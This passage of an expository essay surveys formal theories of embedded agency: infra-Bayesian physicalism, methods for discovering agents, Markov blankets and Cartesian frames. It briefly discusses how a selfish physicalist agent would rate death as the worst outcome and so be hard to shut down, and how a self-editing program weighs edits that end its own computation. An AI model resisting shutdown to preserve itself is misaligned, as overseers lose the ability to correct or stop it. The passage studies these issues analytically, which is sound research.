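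For a selfish agent, death must then be the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about the world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and creating a separate world full of misery never makes things worse. But most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, and many would make preventing them a moral priority.

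Kosoy and Appel themselves find the principle odd and offer four responses, from most to least plausible in their view. The first is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required it, and that a separate theory may be needed for Cartesian agents in a physical universe. The second is that the formalism may be wrong. The third is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so an apparent preference for death may be a belief in some chance of an afterlife. The fourth is to accept the principle and its consequences.

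The first response may explain why humans violate the principle, but it doesn't help someone who wants an AI to act on human preferences. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI that followed the principle would still serve its user well in most realistic cases. It would fail mainly when it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, which would happen only after a lot had already gone wrong. They also give a less remote example, in which an AI serving several people creates a separate world for each, and one person's world contains atrocities against a copy of another. A year after the post, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

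In April 2025, Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a new version of the bridge transform that removes the principle. Kosoy did the mathematics. The new transform starts only from the largest sets that pass the test. In world A, it keeps 10 and 11 together, which implies that the world doesn't run Green. An agent can then act on the losses its designer specified and prefer an empty world to one that contains agony.

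Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021, but expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren confirms that it has a drawback. In a world with one program, two possible outputs and only one physical state, an agent that knows nothing about the program concludes that the world doesn't run it. If the agent's hypothesis instead includes the fact that the output is 1, the agent concludes under the new transform that the world does run it. More knowledge has introduced a possibility that the agent had excluded, which could not happen under the old transform.

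It is still unclear whether this harms learning, because the 2025 version also lacks a theory of learning. Ogren calls that the biggest remaining hole and wants a proof that a physicalist agent's losses will approach those of the best policy. Several proofs in an earlier application to quantum mechanics also relied on monotonicity, so someone would have to check which of them still hold.

### Where percepts and places went

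Physicalism makes computations the basic objects, which makes it easier to compare agents' goals. A Cartesian agent's reward depends on its own actions and observations, so a robot with a camera and a person with eyes have rewards defined over different things. Every physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, so two agents with the same loss function have the same goal.

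The answer to which computations the world runs is also fairly robust to changes in how the modeller describes the physical world. Suppose the positions of the lever's atoms depend on Red only through whether the lever is up or down. Kosoy and Appel prove that describing every atom then gives the same answer as describing only the lever's position.

Merging two hypotheses into one can change which computations the world counts as running. Suppose that a lamp shows a program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The world runs the program under both. If a modeller merges the two hypotheses with equal weight, the lamp's state no longer reveals the output, and the program may no longer count as running. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by applying the transform to each hypothesis before combining the results, but the modeller still has to decide what counts as one hypothesis.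 Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about which computations a world runs.

The agent's location doesn't matter in itself, since a copy of the agent counts the same wherever it is. The 2021 theory keeps percepts in a reduced form. It still fixes a list of possible actions and observations, and the agent is still a program that takes a history of them as input, but they no longer arrive through a special channel in the world. The modeller has to choose the program, and this choice partly determines what counts as the agent, as the boundary used to. Guarantees about learning also require the agent's memory to be reliable, so environments that rewrite an agent's past remain a problem.

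### The edited program is a different program

If the self-editing program deletes the file it needs to start, a physicalist hypothesis can directly describe a world that no longer runs the program. AIXI would instead predict that it keeps choosing keystrokes, but that they have no effect.

A useful edit to the program has a similar consequence. If the program before the edit (version 1) and the program after it (version 2) give different outputs, they are different computations, and a world that runs version 2 may have stopped running version 1. Suppose again that 10 steps are left, and that an edit takes one step and raises the reward from 0.4 to 0.8 a step. Under the selfish loss of 2021, version 1 assumes the worst about every step after the world stops running it. It therefore values the edit at 0 and ordinary work at 4.0, so it doesn't make the edit.

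If its loss instead depends on whether the world runs the user's tests and they pass, it doesn't matter which version wrote the code. The edit is then worth 7.2, and version 1 makes it, even though the edit ends the only computation that the theory would call version 1.

If an edit only renames variables, however, the world is still running version 1 in the theory's terms, provided version 1 can prove that both versions always give the same output. Any world that determines version 2's output then also determines version 1's.

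All of this assumes that the program has correctly identified its own source code. If the file on disk is updated to version 2 while version 1 is still running, a process that reads its source code from that file will look for the wrong version in the world.

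## A thermostat and a cell: finding agents from the outside

A physicalist agent can look for itself in the world because it knows its own source code. An observer looking for other agents usually doesn't have their source code. Given a thermostat or a cell, she has to work out from its behaviour whether it is an agent and where it ends.

### Four choices behind a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer can't decide whether a system is an agent without first making some commitments. They start from a definition that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a commitment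 the observer makes, and they call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

The observer has to choose a boundary before she can ask about anything else. The thermostat could be the box on the wall, or the box and the heater it controls. Jiang showed that, for learning programs, quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice. Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply that a different boundary picks out a different object, but they think their argument still holds because the other three conditions also depend on a choice.

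A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. To decide whether the thermostat is the source of its actions, she needs a set of causal variables. If her model contains only the thermostat, the heater and the room, the heating seems to start with the thermostat. If she adds the person who set the dial, the heating may seem to start with that person.

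Goals are harder to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock rolling downhill fits the goal of rolling downhill. Every behaviour also fits a reward that is always zero, since no action is then better than any other. So the observer needs a rule for deciding which goals are plausible.

She also has to decide what counts as adapting. A working thermostat seems to adapt because it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but its mapping from temperatures to outputs never changes.

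Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They expect this to hold however agency ends up being defined. Their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work.

### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

The claim about causal variables draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a way to find agents by experiment. It treats an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

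Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the cheese in two ways, by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The experimenter can now change the ice or the cheese:

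| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

The mouse must be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese for one round without warning, even a clever mouse will go right as usual. If she moves it for every round, the mouse can learn to go left. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable in the model with a second one, its mechanism, which describes how the first depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. If changing either of the last two changes the decision rule, the experimenter draws an arrow from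 that mechanism to the rule.

Two further experiments show what the mouse wants. In the first, a coin toss, rather than the mouse's position, determines whether it gets cheese. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, so it had been responding because of what its choice could bring about. The algorithm labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility it serves.

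Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the utilities and which of them belong to the same agent. Among other things, every agent must choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. These assumptions are hard to satisfy with a mouse but more realistic for software, where experiments are easier to run. The method also works as a thought experiment.

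Whether an observer finds an agent depends on which variables her model contains. Suppose the mouse leaves scratch marks in the middle square as it sets off, and the marks show which way it chose to go. If she records only the choice and the marks, her model shows that the choice causes the marks. But the mouse doesn't care about the marks, so changing how the floor scratches doesn't change its decision rule. She therefore finds no agent, even though the mouse is behaving exactly as before.

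The choice of which variables to include in a model can also change whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

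The level of detail can even change the number of agents. Some learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. In a detailed model, these are two agents, because the actor tries to choose actions with high predicted reward and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. In a coarser model, they are one agent that seeks reward. Both models are accurate. A third model, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly suggests that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. The method rules this model out, even though it leaves modelers free to choose the variables.

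If someone replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer changes.

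### From "relative" to "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues claim both that agency depends on a reference frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The mouse example shows that these are separate claims. Once an observer has picked her variables, the experiments determine whether there is an agent, whatever answer she would like. And she may have good reasons to prefer some variables to others. For example, she can't use the model with the scratch marks to predict where the mouse will go after someone moves the cheese.

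The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion that can help identify agents from the outside. We can predict a system's behavior from its physical details, from how someone designed it to operate, or from the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance and held, roughly, that a system is an agent if this is the most useful way to understand it.

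Suppose an observer checks the thermostat 100 times. The rule "on when the room is below 20°" and the goal "keep the room at 20°" both predict every check correctly. Someone then replaces the heater with a cooler, and the observer checks 100 more times. The rule still predicts every check correctly, but the goal gets every one wrong, because a thermostat with that goal would now switch on when the room is warm. If a person who knew about the change were operating the switch instead, the goal would be right every time and the rule would be wrong.

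These scores don't depend on the observer's taste, and they give her a reason to treat the person as an agent and the thermostat as a device. They also give her a reason not to treat the rock as an agent, since assuming it has the goal of rolling downhill doesn't help her predict anything about it that she couldn't predict from gravity.

Some relativity remains, because usefulness depends on what she wants to predict and what she can calculate. If nobody ever installs a cooler, the rule and the goal do equally well, and she can use whichever she finds easier. If she could calculate the path of every molecule, she could predict the person without mentioning goals. She still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. But the choice is not arbitrary once her purpose is fixed, so I think the argument of Abel and colleagues supports frame-dependence but not arbitrariness.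 They suggest that one could select frames by their predictive or explanatory power, although they consider it unclear which selection principles are defensible.

### The blanket around a cell

A cell seems a better starting point than a thermostat because it builds and maintains its own membrane. Many researchers have tried to describe such boundaries with Markov blankets, a concept the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off whatever is inside it from everything else.

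Suppose the inside, the blanket and the outside are three variables in a chain, in that order. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each pair of neighbours independently differs 10% of the time. The inside and the outside agree if both pairs match or both differ, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Learning that the outside is 1 therefore raises the probability that the inside is 1 from 50% to 82%. But if you already know that the blanket is 1, that probability is 90%, and learning about the outside doesn't change it.

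Swapping the labels "inside" and "outside" in this chain would not change any of the probabilities. The mathematics separates two sides but does not determine which one is the agent.

In a network where arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes matter because they change what an effect implies about the variable. Suppose a cell and its neighbour each independently release acid with probability 1/2, and the fluid between them turns acidic if either does. If the fluid is acidic, the probability that the cell released acid is 2/3. If you also learn that the neighbour released acid, that probability falls back to 1/2, because the neighbour's acid already explains the acidity. The neighbour's behaviour is therefore part of the cell's blanket, even though it is not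 part of the cell's surface.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has given Markov blankets a much larger role. His free energy principle holds that anything that maintains itself over time must minimise its free energy, which is an upper limit on how improbable its sensory states are under its model of the world. The blanket separates such a system from its surroundings. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. He suggests that a cell's surface may be a Markov blanket, while a candle flame can't have one because gas keeps carrying away the molecules at its surface.

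Friston supported this with a 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles moved through a viscous fluid and affected one another at short range. A third of them couldn't exert electrochemical forces on the others. Once the particles settled into a blob, Friston recorded which particles electrochemically affected which others, and labelled the eight most densely connected as the internal states. He then used the rule about causes and effects to find their blanket. The blanket particles formed a ring around the internal ones, much like a membrane.

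### A property of the cell or of the model

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this treats a property of the model as if it were a thing in the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", a statistical tool for simplifying calculations about a network, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries of living things. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics is not evidence that living things have Friston blankets.

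The simulation illustrates the difference. The particles affect one another through both Newtonian and electrochemical forces, but Friston left the Newtonian ones out of his network without explaining why. He also had to choose the internal particles before he could find their blanket. In any network, choosing a different variable as the inside gives a different blanket. The blanket's resemblance to a membrane is unsurprising, because particles in a dense blob that interact only at short range mostly affect, and are affected by, their neighbours.

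Bruineberg and colleagues pose a dilemma for Friston's followers. If a blanket is only a tool, it can't settle philosophical debates about where an organism or its mind ends. If it is a real boundary, the conclusion depends on further assumptions about the world that must themselves be defended. One published reply is that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to provide a single boundary, and that its extra assumptions need not be arbitrary. This seems right, and it fits the mouse example, where a chosen set of variables gave a definite answer. But it also means that the blanket can't identify an agent without those assumptions.

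A second problem is that the intuition behind Markov blankets comes from networks that have no loops and no time, as Aguilera and Buckley (2022) point out in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*. A cell acts on its surroundings and they act back. Suppose warm water heated the cell five minutes ago. The cell's surface has since cooled, but the cell still contains proteins it made in response to the heat. Finding these proteins should make you think it more likely that warm water is still nearby, even if you know the exact present state of the surface. So the surface doesn't screen off the inside from the outside at that moment.

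A Markov blanket is also not enough to make something an agent. Every block of cells in the Game of Life has an exact blanket, and *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* notes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries too.

### Measuring leaks

Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, handles the problem of time by looking at what happens from one step to the next. He divides the world into four parts. The viscera $V$ are the inside of a living system, and the environment $E$ is everything outside it. Two boundaries separate them, the active boundary $A$, which the viscera mainly control, and the passive boundary $P$, which the environment mainly controls. An animal's muscles might belong to $A$ and its retinas to $P$. Critch calls the result an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because influence flows out through $A$ and in through $P$, and approximate because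 real boundaries leak.

He measures inward leaks by what he calls infiltration:

$$\text{infiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\;\big|\;V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits the present environment provides about the system's next state once you know the system's present state. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values for all steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures leaks that bypass the active boundary on the way from the viscera to the outside.

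Suppose each minute there is a 50% chance of a toxin in the water, and the cell can't sense it. If the membrane keeps the toxin out, infiltration is 0 bits. If the toxin always gets in and leaves a mark, infiltration is 1 bit. If it gets in only half the time, infiltration is about 0.31 bits. If the membrane is tight for nine minutes and open for one, the average infiltration is 0.1 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

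The proteins from the earlier example are no longer a problem, because they belong to $V_t$, which the formula already accounts for. But the measure depends on what usually happens around the cell. If the water never changes and never contains anything harmful, infiltration is 0 however weak the membrane is. To test whether the membrane would keep out a toxin, someone would have to add one to the water, just as the experimenter in Kenton and colleagues' example moves the cheese.

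Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep its boundary in place. In his model, a decision rule takes the current state of the viscera and boundary and gives the next state of the viscera and active boundary, or the probability of each possible next state. The rule ignores the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If a rule keeps describing the system well for a long time, the boundary must have stayed mostly intact, and the system's own choices can't have done much to destroy it.

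This requirement seems weak to me, because a rock that stays as it is also follows a rule that preserves its boundary. Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, but we still need something more to separate a cell from a rock. The adaptation test could provide it, since bacteria might adapt to a change in their environment and rocks would not. If bacteria moved towards a chemical because food appeared near it, and the food later began to appear near a different chemical, the population might evolve to follow the new one.

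Critch wants a definition that AI systems could use to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole, so he needs to distinguish between crossing a boundary and violating it. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each crosses the other's boundary, but there is no violation if each opened its membrane by following its own decision rule. He suspects that colonies of living things tend to develop rules for respecting boundaries because such rules are easier to agree on than more idiosyncratic preferences, but he labels this speculation.

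### Caterpillars and notebooks

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used Markov blankets to argue that the mind is sealed off from the world. He thinks the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions become commands for movement. If tools or other body parts also belonged to the mind, the same organism would contain several overlapping agents, which Hohwy finds unattractive.

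Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, agrees that living things have Markov blankets but denies that any one of them is special. A liver cell has a blanket, and so do the liver and the whole body. A spider's web lies outside its body, but it is part of the system that keeps the spider alive. Clark argues that a notebook can also be part of the system that remembers, if its owner relies on it enough. Being passive doesn't disqualify the notebook, because the stones that birds swallow to grind their food are also passive and still help with digestion.

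An agent can also outlast its blanket. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, and the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar. Clark proposes that the agent is the whole process, in which one set of boundaries replaces another. If an agent were instead whatever a single blanket encloses, the caterpillar would cease to exist when it became a butterfly. People's boundaries change in a similar way when they start to use glasses, notebooks or phones.

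*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* also identifies nested boundaries that sometimes extend into the environment, but it presents Markov blankets as a possible source of precise criteria for where the mind ends. Clark is more sceptical. If two people disagree about whether a facial expression is part of an emotion, asking whether the face is inside the mind's blanket only restates their disagreement. Which blanket matters depends on what they are trying to explain. Dennett's criterion might help them too. Counting the notebook as part of someone's memory may be best for predicting which address she will go to, but counting it as part of her surroundings is better for predicting how she will cope without it.

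### Agents that move

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, raised a more technical objection. Suppose a model's variables describe small regions of space at particular times, and a cell swims left or right depending on a chemical signal. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. If it encloses only the region on the left, it contains the cell only when the cell swims left. If it encloses both regions, it always contains some water that isn't part of the cell. So unless the cell's path is certain in advance, no blanket encloses all of the cell and nothing else.

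Using molecules as the variables doesn't help, because the cell constantly takes in new molecules and expels old ones. A blanket around the molecules that make up the cell today may later enclose molecules scattered across the pond.

John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be a quantity calculated from the model's original variables, rather than a set of those variables. An example is the state of the membrane, wherever the membrane is. This quantity may screen off the cell's inside even though no fixed region does. Critch's definition also allows this, because his boundary can be any function of the world's state and need not occupy a fixed place.

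Demski accepted that his argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption, and *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records that the author removed the argument from a longer post for this reason. But Wentworth's reply creates two problems. If the blanket is part of a causal network, the arrows show which influences go in and which go out. A quantity calculated from the whole state of the world has no arrows, so someone has to work out separately what it causes. Calculating the state of the membrane also requires a way to recognise a membrane. In the recorded conversation, Demski knew of no framework that could do this, Cartesian frames included, though he saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist.

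### The self-editing program without a label

Suppose an observer finds the self-editing program running on a laptop and doesn't know what it is. She could change the tests to reward short files instead of fast ones, and let the program see the results of several edits. If it starts to write shorter files, it has adapted without a designer's help, which the thermostat could not do. If it keeps working through a fixed list of edits, only the programmer who wrote the list would have adapted, and the agent is the programmer and the program together. If she records only the edits and the size of a log that the program ignores, she will find no agent in either case.

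She could also look for a boundary, with the user's messages and the results of commands as its passive part and the program's commands as its active part. A backup tool that silently overwrites the program's notes would then count as infiltration.

If the program copies itself to a second laptop and deletes the original, a blanket around the first laptop's memory no longer contains the running program. The description "the memory of the process that is running these files" would still apply on the second laptop, but the observer could use it only if she had already identified the files.

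If the program doesn't delete the original, this description fits both laptops. Suppose the two copies work on the same project and both aim to make its tests pass. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would label them as one agent, because it assigns decisions that serve the same utility to the same agent. If the user makes some of the edits with the same aim, it would include her too. Kenton and colleagues found this problem in a model of a robot that helps a human and shares the human's goal. They consider the merged agent a mistake and hope to correct it by also considering what each party knows when it decides.

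## Cartesian frames: many ways of splitting one world

Scott Garrabrant, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed a framework for describing the same world with different choices of agent. A modeller can treat a program, its user or the pair as the agent and work out how these descriptions are related, without settling whether the program and user are one agent or two. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) presents the framework as a successor to the loop of actions and percepts in models like AIXI. It is a hybrid model, in which the modeller imposes a split between agent and environment on a world that has no such division.

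### A matrix of possible worlds

A Cartesian frame $C$ over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of two sets and a rule:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

The set $A$ contains the agent's options, $E$ contains the ways the environment could be, and the rule gives the world that results from each pair. If the sets are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each way the environment could be, and a world as each entry. It looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs. A world can be an entire history, so a row can stand for a policy that the agent follows for years. The definition doesn't include percepts or time steps, because Garrabrant wants to derive both from patterns in the matrix.

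*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) uses the example of an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. If the agent has to decide without seeing the weather, it has two options, the top two rows of this table. If it can see the weather first, it has all four options.

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
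| Don't carry one | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

The agent sees the weather in the sense that its options include the bottom two rows. The frame has no channel that carries information about the weather to the agent.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately avoids treating some actions as more basic than others. For example, one can treat carrying an umbrella as a basic action and carrying one only in the rain as a more complicated policy built from it. One can equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite", and build "always carry an umbrella" by choosing between them according to the weather.

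### Controllables and observables

In this framework, a property of the world is a set of worlds, such as the two worlds in which the agent has an umbrella. An agent can ensure a property if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if at least one row lies entirely outside. A property is controllable if the agent can do both. The agent that can't see the weather controls whether it has an umbrella, while the one that can see the weather also controls whether its choice matches the weather.

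Controllables have the same role as outputs in a Cartesian model, but they include an action's consequences as well as the action itself. If a speaker controls both her mouth movements and her words, a modeller doesn't have to decide which is her output.

Observables play the part of inputs. A property $S$ is observable if, for any two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has a row for the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". In each column, this row must match $a_0$ if its own entry is in $S$, and $a_1$ if it is not. For example, if $S$ is "it is raining", $a_0$ is "carry an umbrella" and $a_1$ is "don't carry one", the row that combines them is "carry one only if it rains". Rain is observable in the four-row matrix, which has a suitable row for every pair, but not in the two-row matrix, which has no row that combines its only two options.

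Whatever abilities the agent has, it can't observe whether it has an umbrella. To do so, it would need a row for the policy "if I have an umbrella, don't carry one, and otherwise carry one", and no such row can exist. If the row's entry in the rain column were "umbrella, rain", it would have to match the entry for "don't carry an umbrella", which is "no umbrella, rain". If it were "no umbrella, rain", it would have to match the entry for "carry an umbrella", which is "umbrella, rain".

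The same argument applies to any column that contains worlds both inside and outside $S$, so if $S$ is observable, each column must lie entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it. But if the agent controls $S$, one row lies entirely inside $S$ and another entirely outside, so every column contains a world of each kind. So no property can be both controllable and observable if the matrix has at least one column. If the agent can both observe and ensure $S$, then $S$ is inevitable. One row lies entirely inside $S$, so every column contains a world in $S$, and because $S$ is observable, every column must then lie entirely inside it.

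The definitions give odd-sounding results in extreme cases. If the agent has a row for each of the four worlds and there is only one column, it controls every property that is neither inevitable nor impossible, and those are exactly the properties it can't observe. If the matrix instead has one row and four columns, the agent controls nothing and observes everything. To "observe" a property here means to be able to base a choice on it, and an agent with only one option trivially carries out every conditional policy, even if it perceives nothing.

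### A meteor in every row

Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every entry in this column is the same fifth world, "meteor". The agent now controls nothing. To control a property, it would need one row in which every world has the property and another in which no world does, but both rows contain "meteor", which can't both have the property and lack it. The agent can still ensure weaker properties, such as "there is a meteor or I have an umbrella".

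The modeller can restore the agent's control by assuming that no meteor strikes, which means deleting the third column. This leaves the matrix in the table above, where the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, defines a general version of this operation and calls it assuming. Deleting columns never takes control away from an agent, because if all of a row's entries are in a set, the ones left after the deletion are too.

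I think this is a reasonable account of how people talk about control. Someone who says she controls whether she takes an umbrella is ignoring many ways she might not live to leave the house. But the modeller has to decide which columns to delete, and the matrix doesn't indicate which ones are far-fetched. The agent with the meteor column can also "observe" whether there is a meteor, even though the agent doesn't exist in the worlds where there is one. All its options give the same outcome in that column, so it again carries out the conditional policies trivially.

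### What an agent can observe depends on the description

The same situation can have different observables at different levels of detail. Garrabrant's example in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) is an AI that receives a number and says whether it is prime. Working out the answer makes the machine hot. It can also answer without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy and answer without thinking. Each world records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right and whether the machine is hot:

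| AI's option | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out and answer correctly | Right, hot | Right, hot |
| Work it out and answer incorrectly | Wrong, hot | Wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | Right, cool | Wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | Wrong, cool | Right, cool |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | Right, hot | Wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | Wrong, hot | Right, hot |

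If the modeller ignores heat, the last two rows become copies of the two above them. The remaining four rows contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI can base any choice on whether the number is prime, which makes primality observable.

If the modeller keeps track of heat, primality is not observable. For it to be observable, the AI would need a policy of saying "prime" without thinking if the number is prime and "not prime" without thinking otherwise. That policy requires a row that reads "right, cool" in both columns. The AI has no such row, because it can only be right in both cases by doing the calculation, which makes it hot.

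A coarser description can therefore add observables. If both descriptions can express a property, moving to the coarser one never makes that property unobservable or changes whether the agent controls it. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes that what is observable depends on the level of description as well as on the observer and the thing observed.

The definition also has the strange consequence that an agent can gain an observation by giving up options. If the AI commits itself to options that make it hot, it loses two options, and the four remaining rows contain every combination of right and wrong answers. Primality then becomes observable even in the detailed description, although the AI is no better at arithmetic.

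This happens because the definition requires an agent that bases its choice on a fact to end up in exactly the same world as an agent that would have made that choice anyway. Real observers rarely meet this requirement. Someone who takes an umbrella because she saw rain has different memories from someone who always takes one, so if the description of each world included the state of her brain, she wouldn't count as observing the rain.

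A modeller must therefore leave some of what happens inside an agent out of the description to say that the agent has inputs. The choice of which details to record determines what counts as an input, much as the choice of boundary determined what counted as a state in Jiang's Atari example, so choosing a level of abstraction is already part of drawing a boundary.

### Agents within agents

Moving the boundary changes the matrix in ways we can describe exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two basic ways one agent can be a subagent of another. An additive subagent has the same columns but fewer rows. In their example, a driver can take the seaside road, the motorway or a country road. If she commits to not taking the country road, she becomes an additive subagent of the driver she was before.

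A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. Rohin Shah, who summarised the framework in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each press a big red button. The worlds record only whether someone has pressed the button. If the agent is the team, the matrix has one column and the team controls the button. If the agent is Alice, Bob belongs to the environment:

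| Alice's option | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Pressed | Pressed |
| Don't press | Pressed | Not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button gets pressed, but she can't prevent it, so she doesn't control whether it gets pressed. What an agent controls depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. The framework lets the modeller calculate what an agent gains or loses when the boundary moves, but it doesn't remove this dependence.

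Garrabrant and colleagues call the move from the team to Alice externalizing, because part of the agent's choice becomes part of the environment. They prove that one can reach any subagent in two steps, by first making a commitment and then externalizing part of the remaining choice.

Externalizing also gives the framework a way to represent time. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob play chess, and each of Alice's rows is a policy for the whole game. Bob's first move is not observable in this frame, because Alice has to make her own first move before she sees it. If the modeller treats Alice's first move as part of the environment, Bob's reply becomes observable to the agent that makes the rest of her moves. As the game goes on and the modeller externalizes more of her moves, the agent controls less of the game and observes more of it.

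Some differences between matrices don't matter. Two rows with the same entry in every column give the agent the same choice, and the same goes for identical columns. Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent if deleting the duplicates makes them match. Suppose a shop has either apples or oranges, and may or may not have chocolate, which gives four columns. A customer may ask for chocolate, and otherwise gets whichever fruit the shop has. If the worlds record only how much she enjoys her snack, and she likes both fruits equally, each apple column duplicates the matching orange column, so only two columns remain.

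A coarse description may also lose information about who belongs to a team. Alice's and Bob's separate matrices are the same, and both are consistent with a third person, Charlie, who might press the button too. Someone with only these two matrices can't recover the team's matrix. Shah notes that one could recover it if the worlds recorded who pressed the button.

### Dividing objects or dividing possibilities

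Most of the boundaries in the previous sections enclosed things, such as particles, squares on a grid or parts of a laptop. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), a response to Andrew Critch's work on the directed blankets of living systems, Garrabrant argues that it is usually better to divide up the ways the world could be instead.

Suppose the world is a list $r$ of basic objects, each of which can be in various states. One way to pick out an agent is to divide the list into the objects inside the agent, $a$, and the objects outside it, $e$. This is a partition of the list. The other way starts from the set $S$ of all possible states of the whole world, and expresses each state as a combination of a state of the agent and a state of the environment. This is a factorization of the set:

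$$r=a\sqcup e\qquad\text{or}\qquad S=A\times E$$

Every partition of the objects gives a factorization of the states, but some factorizations don't come from any partition of the objects. Take a world with two squares, each black or white, which has four possible states. The obvious factorization uses the colour of the left square and the colour of the right square. Another uses the colour of the left square and whether the two squares match. These two facts also determine the state completely, and you can't infer either from the other. Whether the squares match is therefore a valid factor, although it doesn't correspond to any square or set of squares.

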